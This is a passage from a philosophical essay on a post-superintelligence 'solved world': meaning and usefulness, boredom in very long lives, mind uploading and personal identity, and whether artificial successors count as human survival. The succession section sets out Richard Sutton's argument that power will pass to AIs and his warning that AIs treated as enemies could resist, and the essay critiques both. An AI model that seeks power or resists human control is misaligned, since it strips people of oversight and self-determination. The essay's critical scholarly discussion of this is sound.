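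This last part matters most, because it also gives her a reason for the afternoon's practice. But it depends on her brother preferring to listen to her rather than to a machine. Bostrom expects some AI companions to be far better company than most people. If her brother came to prefer one, her practice would be a private game again.

Alexander finds this kind of purpose gimmicky when people create it deliberately, as in his example of one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The birthday is different, because the brother wanted to hear his sister play whether or not she needed something to do. He can also have most of this day without accepting any treatment, including the walking, swimming, practising and asking people for things. He would miss only the programmed happiness and sharper hearing.

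Bostrom also thinks that once people's urgent problems were gone, they would discover quieter values that those problems had obscured, such as honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. This is a hopeful guess. The nearest evidence comes from people who are already free of material need. Some of them do find such values, while others compete for status, for example by buying ever longer yachts.

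### Being needed

The only thing the sister made better that Tuesday was her brother's evening. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes what the philosopher John Danaher calls the severance problem. Automation can cut the connection between what people do and whether the world improves, because things would go just as well without them.

Hammerton says Bostrom accepts that this counts as a loss under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to direct themselves towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom replies that life in utopia could be rich enough in beauty and pleasure to make up for having less meaning. He also argues that people could direct themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, which utopia would make easier, and he develops a theory of meaning that allows for this. Hammerton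 objects that the first reply needs some way of weighing meaning against other goods, and that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against its rivals.

Appreciation does seem a thin substitute for helping. A woman who loves justice will be glad to see a machine deliver it, but she may also have wanted to contribute. Alexander defends Bostrom by pointing out that most people today aren't transforming society either and are "just sort of getting by". But people who are just getting by are still useful to others, and deep redundancy threatens that usefulness. A bus driver, for example, takes hundreds of people to work, and her children would be much worse off without her.

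People can enjoy doing things that machines do better. *Ten Hard Problems* suggests that competition between humans may be enough, since sport has kept its meaning despite superhuman machines. People still play and watch chess, for example, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Alexander doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly what she would lift in a year's time, the medal would go to whoever never missed a session. If everyone had a robot body, it would go to whoever could afford the best one. That would ruin many competitions for spectators, but it would matter less to someone who runs to beat her time from last year.

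Alexander's favorite idea in Bostrom's book, which mentions it only briefly, is to create zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really can die. Alexander asks what should happen if she lies there begging for rescue. Somebody would have to decide beforehand whether her earlier choice was binding. He notes that this is a political question and that Bostrom barely discusses politics as a source of meaning, whereas Arendt would have started with politics. A machine may be able to predict the consequences of every possible rule about rescue, but that doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. If people keep making such decisions themselves, they keep what Arendt called action, and a reason to learn and argue.

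### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't remember getting into the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and not just feel as if we're doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

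If Nozick is right, the first two parts of Bostrom's answer can't be enough, because the tank provides both pleasure and texture. The sister's swim and her sonata pass his test because she really does them. An evening with an artificial friend that felt nothing would partly fail it. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, said that talking to such a friend would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom replied that people might forget the question once they got used to it. That may be true, but forgetting the question doesn't answer Nozick's objection, since the woman in the tank has forgotten it too.

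People may refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. About half chose to stay, which suggests that contact with reality was not what mattered most to them. The other half chose to leave, even though they knew nothing about the life they would be entering.

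Alexander half-seriously suggests that a bored inhabitant of utopia might erase her memory and live for a century as an improved Napoleon. She would mistakenly feel that the fate of Europe depended on her, so this would be Nozick's experience machine with hardship added.

### Boredom in a very long life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would necessarily become unappealing to creatures like us. His example, quoted in *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014), comes from a play by Karel Čapek in which a court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By the age of 342, she is bored, indifferent and cold.

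Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel can be one, but wanting a painless visit to the dentist can't, because it matters only if the person is going to be alive anyway. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or exhaust all her categorical desires. If her character keeps changing and gives her new ones, it's unclear why she should look forward to a future that belongs to someone so different. The next section covers whether that person would still be her.

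One reply is that some of these desires never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the examples of a scientist's desire to discover how the universe works and the desire for love and friendship. The scientist is a poor example in a world where machines have already made the discoveries. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might treat ignorance as a scarce good and save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. Friendship is a better example, because friends change and there is always more to find out about them.

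John Martin Fischer gave another reply in 1994, which the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises. Some pleasures wear out after one or two experiences, but others can be repeated if enough time passes in between. If the sister hears her favourite opera once a year for 1,400 years, she will hear it fewer times than a daily tea drinker has tea in four years. Bostrom uses tea as an example of a pleasure that may be worth as much at age 200 as at 100.

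Repeatable pleasures are an answer to the claim that boredom is inevitable, but they don't show that a life made up of them would be worth continuing for ever. Williams could say that tea is pleasant only for someone who already has a reason to be alive. In their 2014 paper, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reject the idea that immortality must be boring and distinguish several kinds of immortality and boredom. The sister's case is easier than Williams's, because she will almost certainly die one day. Elina also had particular reasons to be miserable, since everyone she knew grew old and died and she lived under a series of false names. The sister will lose her brother, but many of her friends will live as long as she does.

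### Competition

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also objects, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), that the world would never be solved enough for these problems to arise. Evolution requires only that some things reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do so. An AI that copied itself and made its copies keep to a stable design would start a lineage. If its copies multiplied faster than they perished, their number would grow exponentially. Lineages would then compete with one another, and even beings with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with them for energy and space.

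Expansion into space wouldn't remove the pressure. Suppose the copies spread out from Earth at almost the speed of light and double in number every century. After 10,000 years, another century adds only about 3% to the volume they can reach, but their number still doubles. Schwitzgebel thinks the competition needn't be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But he expects any future without competition to be unstable, because a single lineage can start it.

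A single authority that controlled all copying could prevent this, if it lasted. Bostrom calls a world coordinated at the highest level a singleton and thinks one might emerge from the transition. More importantly, scarcity alone wouldn't make human effort useful again. If two superintelligences are fighting over a mountain, neither needs the brother's help, and the fight could endanger him if he lives there. The scarcity Schwitzgebel describes would give purpose to those who can compete but make survival harder for everyone else, a problem later sections discuss.

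The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom imagines people with values like his own living for eons, although values have changed greatly within a few centuries and will keep changing. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Changing values are a good reason to distrust any picture of the year 10,000, but a weaker reason to distrust one of the first few decades, when many of the people living in utopia will have grown up before it.

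### What no technology removes

Even a plastic world would have limits. Some goods are positional, meaning their value depends on having more or better than other people. Bostrom imagines a billionaire with a 200-metre yacht whose rival builds one of 210 metres. The first man can add 20 metres to his, but however rich the world becomes, they can't both own the longest yacht. Likewise, only one person can win a race or be the most admired poet in the city.

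Other people's free choices are also beyond anyone's control. The sister could ask a machine to make a man love her, and it might be able to do so by altering his brain, but then he wouldn't have chosen her.

Technology also can't change the past. A mother who missed her daughter's childhood because of work will always have missed it. Erasing the memory can remove her regret, but she will still have been absent. Rejuvenation can't help anyone who died before it arrived, unless enough of their brain has survived.

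Physics limits how much energy anyone can use and how fast anything can travel. Someone on Earth could not chat with a friend on a planet four light years away, because each reply would take at least eight years. Other things are logically impossible. For example, nobody can be certain of rescue and also climb a mountain where a fall would kill them.

Some of these limits leave people with things to do. If a race is open only to humans, a human has to run it, and if a sister has hurt her brother, the apology has to come from her. Bostrom told Bi that people may also want priests, politicians and prostitutes to be human, even if machines could do the same work. So some human effort would still be needed, mostly for things people want from one another, but it may not be enough to fill everyone's day.

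### When the nature no longer fits

The brother's circumstances could therefore change almost completely while his evolved nature stayed the same. He would still want to be useful, if that is part of his nature, but almost nobody would have any use for him. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* calls it a fantasy that humans would rule such a world while keeping their biology and the desires they evolved on the African savanna, and argues that they would want to change.

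Appetite suggests how that might happen. It evolved when food was often scarce, and it now causes trouble for people who have plenty. Many have tried willpower, and millions now take drugs that reduce their appetite. Hardly anyone would prefer to make food scarce again. In a post-instrumental world, the sister could have her wish to be useful reduced in the same way. If most people did this, and if the wish is an evolved one, human nature would have changed in both Machery's sense and Samuels's.

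The wish to be useful may come from a culture of work, which a culture of leisure could replace within a few generations without changing anyone's brain. Arendt blamed the modern glorification of labour, and noted that Aristotle didn't count labour or craft among the ways of life fit for free people. But the free citizens of Athens filled their days with politics and wanted their deeds to matter to one another, so the wish to matter to other people may lie much deeper than the wish for a job.

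A mismatch is a reason to change human nature, but not a decisive one. Hunger in front of a full fridge isn't a sign that anything is missing. But if being useful to others is good in itself, wanting to be useful is a sign of a real loss, and removing that desire would only stop the sister from noticing the loss. The brother, who won't alter himself, would have to change his surroundings. He could move to a place where machines don't help and residents have to grow their own food. Alexander imagines utopia having its own Amish, who would go hungry if the corn failed. The brother's neighbours there would depend on his work, but only as long as everybody kept the machines out.

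## When a changed or artificial successor counts as our survival

If the sister has her wish to be useful reduced, and then makes a few hundred other changes over the next thousand years, her brother's descendants may wonder whether she is still alive. If nearly everyone does the same, they may wonder whether humanity is. People use the word "survival" for at least four things:

- A person survives if somebody in the future is that same person.
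- A species survives if it still has living members, whether or not anyone alive today is among them.
- A lineage survives if the species has living descendants, even if they belong to a new species. The small feathered dinosaurs that gave rise to birds are extinct, for example, but their lineage is doing well.
- What people value survives if the future contains enough of it, whoever is there. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and not because it is *Homo sapiens*.

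If a plague killed everyone except the people of one island, the species would survive even though about eight billion people would die. The table lists verdicts on four futures, assuming in each that nobody else is left.

| Who is left | The same persons | *Homo sapiens* | Its lineage | What people value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejuvenated humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though with few children |
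| Gradually altered posthumans with living bodies | Disputed once the changes add up | Not if they have become a separate species | Yes | Depends on which changes they choose |
| Emulations | Disputed | No | Only if copying a brain counts as descent | Much of it, if emulations are conscious |
| Artificial minds with no human past | No | No | Only if making or teaching a mind counts as descent | Some of it, if they are conscious and care about similar things |

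### Organism, brain or mind

On the organism account, which philosophers call animalism, the sister is a living human animal and survives as long as that animal stays alive. Its defenders point out that the animal sitting in her chair has a working brain and therefore thinks. If she were something other than the animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair.

The organism account has trouble with transplants. Suppose surgeons move the upper part of the sister's brain into a donor's body, and the woman who wakes up remembers the sister's life and asks for her brother. The old body goes on breathing but can no longer think. Most people would say that the sister has a new body, but on the organism account she is still the old body.

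On the brain account, she goes wherever her living brain goes, which is the answer most people expect. But its defenders have to explain why the tissue itself matters, and not just what it does. If a disease wiped out every memory and trait she had, and the same brain then learned everything afresh, her brother would take little comfort in the cells being the same.

On the psychological account, a person survives if someone later has memories, intentions and a character that grew out of that person's through an unbroken chain of causes. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* says that versions of this account differ over which mental states count, how many have to last, and whether the chain has to run through the same brain. If the same brain isn't required, a person could survive as an emulation, provided the emulation had a mind.

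Philosophers are divided on what counts as survival. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), David Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological account of personal identity and 17% a biological one. In the same survey, 38% thought a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, while 31% thought the person would die. David Bourget and Chalmers asked about uploading itself in a new survey in 2020, and 27% answered survival and 54% death.

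### Parfit on why identity may not matter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether some future person will be them. One of his arguments uses a range of imaginary operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells, making him very slightly like Greta Garbo at 30 in body and mind. Each further operation replaces a few more cells, and the last leaves a perfect copy of Garbo and nothing of Parfit.

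He would survive the mildest operation but not the last. If there is always a definite answer, one handful of cells must make the difference between life and death. Parfit could not believe that. He concluded that in the middle of the range, once we know how much of the person's body and mind is left, there is no further fact about whether the person has survived.

Parfit also imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. His body is failing, and his brothers' brains have been destroyed, so surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, since people can live with half a brain. But both work, and two men wake up with his memories. He can't be both, because they are two different people who could lead separate lives, and neither has a better claim to be him. Strictly speaking, then, he is neither of them. Yet it would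 be strange for him to fear this as much as death, because each man has everything that one successful transplant would have preserved.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is being psychologically connected to a later person in the right way, which he called relation R. One person can have this relation to two successors but can't be identical to both.

The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that division is a rare exception, so even if caring about both successors makes sense there, it need not show that identity is unimportant in ordinary life, where one person always continues as one. This reply is fair for now, but emulation would make division routine, because anyone who could run a digital mind could copy it.

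### Replacing a brain part by part

Chalmers imagines technicians replacing 1% of a brain each month with a silicon circuit that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, until no living tissue is left after 100 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a faster version in *Mind Children* (1988), in which the patient stays awake and can press a button to compare each simulated layer with the tissue it is about to replace.

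If the sister agrees to this, her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade out or continue. Chalmers thinks a sudden end is the least likely. If her consciousness vanished when the technicians installed one circuit, they could repeat the experiment with ten smaller circuits, and then with even smaller ones. They would eventually find either that the change was gradual or that replacing a single neuron ended her consciousness.

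Chalmers also thinks fading is unlikely. Halfway through, the sister might see only in black and white, yet she would still praise the colour of the roses and believe she saw it. She would be badly out of touch with her own experience even though every part of her brain was working properly. He concludes that consciousness most probably continues throughout, and that an emulation with the same organisation as the brain would be conscious too.

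Moravec's button wouldn't settle whether the sister's experience had faded. The circuits send the same signals to her mouth as her neurons did, so she would report that all was well either way. People can be very wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for instance, are blind and insist that they can see. But their brains are damaged, and their mistake becomes clear when they walk into furniture. If the sister's experience faded, she would be just as wrong without any malfunction. That counts against fading, unless consciousness depends on the living tissue itself, which the technicians have been removing throughout the procedure.

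Chalmers then argues that the woman at the end is still the sister. She is surely the same person after one month as before it, and so on for each later month. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C, so the woman after 100 months is the sister. Anyone who denies this has to say either that a particular 1% of her brain, or even a single neuron, made the difference, or that she died by degrees. Chalmers answers that if gradual replacement kills by degrees, so may the ordinary replacement of matter in everyone's brain.

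The comparison with ordinary replacement is weak because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, replacing their own molecules as part of staying alive, whereas every neuron dies in the sister's operation. Someone who holds the brain account can therefore accept that a person survives the everyday process but deny that a person survives the operation, although she must either say that survival comes in degrees or pick a point at which it ends.

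### The objection from duplication

Chalmers also sets out an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a scanner reads the sister's brain without harming it, and she gets up from the table while her emulation wakes up in a computer. It seems natural to say that the woman by the table is the sister, so the emulation isn't her. But the emulation would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed her brain, so it wouldn't be her in that case either, and a destructive scan would kill her.

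One answer is that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. On this view, an emulation of the sister's brain is the sister if her brain is gone, but not if it is still there. The drawback is that her survival could depend on what a technician does to somebody else.

Parfit answers that she survives as both, in the sense that matters. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for optimists about uploading, but it leaves open which of the two would own her flat.

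Gradual replacement avoids the objection because there are never two of her. But Chalmers points out that the technicians could speed it up from years to hours, then to seconds, and finally replace the whole brain at once. Instant replacement looks much like scanning a brain and building a copy, so anyone who accepts that she survives the slow process has to say how fast it can go before she no longer does.

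In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber defends only gradual uploading as a way to survive. His argument rests on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. A brain uploaded gradually keeps working and producing its own later states, whereas a scan creates a record of the brain that is used to produce something new. People often think about ships this way. They consider a ship the same one if its planks are replaced one at a time, but consider a replica built from the plans a new ship.

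Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a mind can be uploaded only if minds are abstract, as novels are. A novel survives the burning of any one copy, but it can also exist in a thousand copies at once, whereas the leading accounts of identity treat people as particular things. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to survive by being transmitted to a computer. It is less clearly a problem for gradual replacement, because a particular thing, such as a ship, can have all its parts replaced without being transmitted anywhere.

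Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would survive a destructive scan as well, but would hesitate before having one.

A still more hopeful proposal is that people might come back after death. Sina News' *图灵奖获得者萨顿：AI如何理解死亡* (2026) reports a July talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error. He said that an AI dies when it stops running and can start again when the power returns, and that people may one day rebuild human minds digitally after death. But a machine that has lost power still has its memory on disk, while a brain begins to lose its structure soon after death.

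To rebuild a dead person whose brain had not been preserved, a superintelligence would have to work from records. Chalmers discusses rebuilding Einstein from his writings, recordings and genes, and thinks the result might come close to the original. But a machine that rebuilt a woman's dead brother from letters, videos and her memories would have to guess at everything he had never told anyone.

### Agar's wager

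Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks the sister should refuse the digital mind without waiting for philosophers to agree. He presents her choice as a bet on which of two people is right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that a suitable computer would really think, while the philosopher John Searle holds that it would only shuffle symbols. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages in Chinese. He follows a rule book that tells him which characters to write in reply. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand what he is writing.

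If the sister refuses to upload, she lives whether Kurzweil or Searle is right. If she accepts, she lives with far greater powers if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, she dies and a machine that feels nothing takes her place. Agar allows that she may be 80% sure of Kurzweil's view, but says the remaining 20% is enough to make uploading irrational.

Whether it is enough depends on how much better the digital life would be. Count the life she would have if she refused as 1 and a successful digital life as *u*, and let *p* be the probability that uploading kills her. Accepting is better on average only if

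(1 − *p*) × *u* > 1, which means *u* > 1/(1 − *p*).

If there is a 20% chance that she would not survive emulation, the digital life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the rejuvenated one. If rejuvenation would give her 1,400 years and emulation 10,000, she should choose emulation on life expectancy alone.

Agar answers that a rejuvenated woman with a modestly improved brain wouldn't value the extra benefits of emulation in proportion to their size. Most people would choose a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though both are worth $100,000 on average. The woman can already learn languages, play better bridge and watch her family grow. She has few desires that only an emulation could satisfy, and a vast increase in intelligence might make her stop caring about the ones she has. Agar compares telling her this to telling parents that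 they will one day stop caring about their children.

This makes refusal reasonable for many people, but not for everyone. A mathematician who badly wants to understand the proofs that machines produce may well value the digital life at more than 1.25 times her present one. Agar himself makes an exception for dying people, since they have little to lose. The brother, who is 85 and has declined rejuvenation, therefore has more reason to accept than his sister.

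The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that "avoid anything that might entail death" is a useless rule, because too many actions carry that risk. The sister, for example, might die driving to her brother's party. This answers Agar's claim that anyone who isn't certain should refuse, but not his fuller argument, which requires the risk to be substantial. Levy also thinks the risk is probably lower than Agar supposes, and at 2% the digital life would need to be only about 2% better to justify the risk.

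The sister could also wait. With a healthy young body, she would have about a 3.4% chance of dying in the next fifty years, which is much less than 20%. But waiting helps only if someone finds a test for consciousness in the meantime. Agar doubts that questioning people who have already uploaded would be such a test, since they would insist that they were conscious whether or not they were.

The bet also leaves out the possibility that the emulation is conscious but isn't the sister. This would be as bad for her as Searle's outcome, because she would be dead, but very different for everyone else, because someone would now exist who remembers them and can be hurt.

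### A thousand years of small changes

Suppose the sister refuses emulation, keeps her living brain and improves it a little every year, each year retaining 99% of the memories, aims and traits she had the year before. At that rate she would retain about 60% of her 20-year-old self at age 70, which is similar to an ordinary life. A thousand years after her first treatment, she would retain about one part in 23,000 of the person she was when she took it.

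Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement applies only partly here. In that case, each new circuit left her mind exactly as it was, so even a hundred replacements would not change it. Here each step changes her slightly, and the changes accumulate. Chalmers still extends his conclusion to enhancement, and thinks a person can survive even a complete overhaul if each stage continues the one before it well enough.

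Parfit distinguished connectedness from continuity. Connectedness is the number of direct links between a person at one time and at another, such as remembering a party or still meaning to finish a book. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. The sister at 1,070 is continuous with the sister at 70 but hardly connected to her. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that if direct links ran out after 137 years, we might count the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, as many overlapping people.

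On the organism and brain accounts, the woman of 1,070 is the sister because she has remained the same animal with the same living brain. On those accounts, an emulation made tonight would not be her, even though it would remember this morning's breakfast and love the same brother. Someone who cares most about connectedness would instead say that tonight's emulation, if it is conscious, preserves far more of what matters than the living woman will in a thousand years.

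*Weak transhumanism* describes Agar's view that radical enhancement breaks the continuity between a person's earlier and later selves, because the enhanced self finds earlier experiences boring and soon forgets them. It responds that a series of moderate enhancements could have the same result. If so, avoiding large jumps wouldn't prevent the loss. But ordinary memories fade too, so much of this loss would happen over time without any enhancement. Near-perfect recall might even slow it, if the enhanced person still cared about what she remembered.

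Growing up is a similar change, and few people regard it as dying. An adult remembers nothing of being a baby and shares hardly any of its interests. The comparison helps only partly, because a baby has no plans or commitments that the adult could abandon. The sister has promised to look after her brother's grave, so she has good reason to ask whether the woman of 1,070 will want to.

### Whether an artificial mind could be one of us

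If only artificial minds with no human past are left, nobody has survived as a person. Sauchelli argues that this may not settle whether it is a future without us. People who warn that AI might kill us all seldom explain who "us" includes, and he thinks the answer depends on what sort of thing a human being fundamentally is.

If "we" means members of *Homo sapiens*, no AI can be one of us, and we would also become extinct if our descendants slowly evolved into a new species, even if they spoke our languages and enjoyed our books. Few writers on extinction accept that. Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says such evolution would not in itself be a cause for concern. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

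| What we are | Could an AI be one of us? | Are we extinct if only AIs are left? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes |
| Living organisms suitably related to *Homo sapiens* | Not if it is made of silicon | Yes |
| Minds that need living tissue | Only if it has such tissue | Yes, if the AIs are made of silicon |
| Minds that need only the right organisation | Yes, if it has what makes us persist, such as consciousness and continuity of memory | Not necessarily |

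Suppose a plague kills every human, and conscious AIs that did nothing to cause it carry on. Sauchelli concludes that, on the view in the last row, these AIs may be some of us, "perhaps as our exceptionally gifted brethren". On the same view, an event that cut everybody off from their memories would also be a catastrophe, since it might end us even if every body stayed alive.

The conclusion needs an extra premise about groups. Even if an AI is the same sort of thing as the brother, its survival isn't his, any more than a stranger's is. A group can outlive its members, as a chess club can, but only if new members join it. If being a conscious mind with lasting memories were enough to belong to our group, aliens with such minds in another galaxy would already belong, and no disaster on Earth could make us extinct while they lived. A successor therefore needs some relation to actual humans,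 and it is unclear whether having been built by them is enough.

Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems count as one of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness. He also rejects the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, which includes having a human body because that may matter to people. He thinks kinship based on having human bodies needs a stronger justification before it can guide policy.

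### The case for succession

Some people would welcome artificial successors whether or not they count as us. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes Moravec's prediction that the human race will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called such machines "mind children". He also thought people could join them, because he believed a person is a pattern and survives in any body that carries it on. Goldwater's objection applies to this view, since two bodies can carry the same pattern.

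Comparing artificial successors to children is appealing because parents expect their children to replace them and are usually glad of it. But parents also know that their children can feel and will belong to the same family and species. They don't expect to die early so that their children can inherit, whereas Moravec's word "usurped" suggests that the successors would seize our place.

Sutton makes a fuller case. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he argued in four steps:

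1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Power will therefore pass to AIs, or to people augmented by AI. The steps about research are easy to accept after the last two years. Sutton relies too heavily on the lack of a single authority, because countries can hold back without one. No laboratory is known to have cloned a human, for example, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. Restraint is harder with AI because a country would gain little from cloning people but might gain a great deal from having the best AI.

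The last step is the least secure. The cleverest humans don't run most countries, even though humans gained power over chimpanzees by being cleverer. A machine that had no use for power, or was built to leave decisions to people, might not take it. People might still give it power, a possibility later sections examine.

Even if all four steps hold, they establish only that succession will happen, not that we should welcome it. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said that people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. But a step isn't better just because it comes later. Embracing succession won't affect whether it happens if it is inevitable, and if enthusiasm can bring it about sooner, people are entitled to ask first whether they want it.

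In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, Sutton says people should treat AIs as children, not as tools or slaves, and guide and teach them by showing compassion and fairness until they become independent. He warns that treating them as enemies could make them resist. This advice is sensible if AIs learn values as children do, but a child is born with a human brain, and an AI may learn quite different lessons from the same kindness.

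Sutton is also trying to build such minds. He left the company Keen in July to develop an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, as a brain does, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

### Taking the human side

Daniel Faggella, in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Any answer needs a standard of worth, and Bernard Williams thought that humans can use only their own.

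In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Williams rejected the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. He argued that things matter to somebody, and that the universe has no point of view from which humans matter more or less than other things. So a woman can save a human before another creature because humans are important to her, without believing that they are important to the cosmos. He also imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who could manage the world better than people do, and thought that anyone tempted to help them against other humans should ask themselves whose side they are on.

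This answers Sutton's appeal to the universe's pride in its next step, since the universe can't feel pride. It also gives Finneron-Burns a reply to Sauchelli, because loyalty to one's own kind may not need further justification, just as parents don't have to prove that their daughter is better than other children to be loyal to her.

Loyalty has limits. A mother may feed her own children first, but she may not poison the neighbours' children. Similarly, humans who put one another first may still owe a great deal to conscious machines. It is also unclear whether loyalty follows the species. If a woman becomes an emulation, her brother will probably still be on her side. Williams's argument is therefore weaker against successors who used to be family than against strangers.

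The philosopher Émile Torres objects to both kinds of successor. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026), Torres describes a "digital eschatology" in Silicon Valley, a belief that digital beings will and should dominate the future. Torres quotes a 2017 post in which Sam Altman wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. Torres thinks merging would also replace us, because uploaded people would be a new species, able to swap memories so freely that they might become a single hive mind.

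Torres is right about the species, but on a psychological account of survival, individual people could still survive as long as they stayed distinct. The hive mind is a better objection, because a woman whose memories were mixed with those of a million others would be hard to identify. But that objection applies only to pooling memories, which an emulation could decline to do. Torres also claims that nearly everyone in the industry expects a digital future. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement on 1 May that OpenAI wants to augment people, not replace them, though Torres doubts that he means it.

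Torres's most useful distinction is between technology that improves the human condition and technology that replaces it. A pacemaker is clearly the first kind and universal uploading the second. Rejuvenation is harder to classify because it cures disease but also ends the kind of life in which each generation makes room for the next. Torres adds that the industry is pursuing the merge whether the public wants it or not. That complaint holds on any account of identity, because even a person who expects to survive uploading has no right to upload somebody who doesn't expect to survive it.

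### Heirs that feel nothing

All the arguments for welcoming successors assume that the successors would be conscious. In 2014 Bostrom described a possible future full of technological marvels in which no one is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Such a civilisation might prove theorems and fill the galaxy with cities, but nobody would enjoy any of it. If happiness is part of what people value, almost nothing of value would have survived.

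Chalmers's argument gives less support for consciousness in an AI with no human past than in an emulation. It starts from a conscious brain and keeps the same organisation while the material changes. Such an AI was never organised like a brain, so even if the argument is right, it shows only that being made of silicon doesn't prevent consciousness, not that the AI feels anything. What the AI said about its own feelings would be weak evidence if it had learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

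If a whole civilisation makes Agar's bet, his exception for the dying no longer applies, because humanity as a whole isn't terminally ill. If the sister lost the bet, her brother could mourn her, but if machines had replaced everyone, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Unlike the sister, a civilisation can guard against this by keeping people like her brother alive alongside the new minds it builds.

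## Whether human nature should be preserved

A civilisation that keeps people like the brother alive still has to decide whether everyone else may change. People who want to preserve human nature rarely defend every typical human trait. They argue that something valuable depends on people staying roughly as they are, so each argument has to be judged on whether it does.

### Equal rights

Fukuyama's argument in *Our Posthuman Future* starts from political equality:

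1. People can claim equal rights only if they share something that gives them a higher moral status than other creatures.
2. What they share is an essential human quality, which he calls Factor X. It isn't reason, language or any other single capacity, but the whole set of human traits working together, and it comes from the genes of the species.
3. Engineering would give some people a different set of traits.
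4. Either those people or the ones left behind might then lose their claim to equality.

Fukuyama cites Thomas Jefferson's remark that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, meaning that they were not born to be ruled. He asks what will happen to political rights once clinics can breed some people to be ruled and others to rule.

Hull's point that people can lack typical human traits and still be human is an objection to the second step. If having most of the traits is enough for Factor X, a woman with near-perfect recall has it too. Fukuyama could reply that a man who lost his speech in a stroke was at least born with the genes of the species. But apart from a few edits, the woman was born with those genes too.

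Bostrom answers that dignity can mean either moral status, a right to basic respect that nobody can take away, or excellence or nobility, which people have in very different degrees. He thinks a posthuman could have both. He suspects that Fukuyama imagines respect as a fixed quantity, so that granting it to posthumans would take it from infants, disabled people or unmodified humans. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and non-white people without anyone else losing it.

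This record is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test Fukuyama's fear. Those newcomers had the same capacities as the people who had kept them out, and they asked to be treated as equals. Posthumans might be able to prove that they are more capable than everyone else, and might ask for more than equality. The end of this section covers the separate dispute over whether they would be entitled to more.

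### Being designed by somebody else

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that people can treat each other as free equals partly because nobody designed anybody else. A girl can challenge her upbringing and reject it as an adult, but she can't reject a genome her parents chose to make her musical. By choosing it, they have become joint authors of her life without asking her, and she can never do the same to them. Habermas accepted gene therapy for grave diseases because doctors can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

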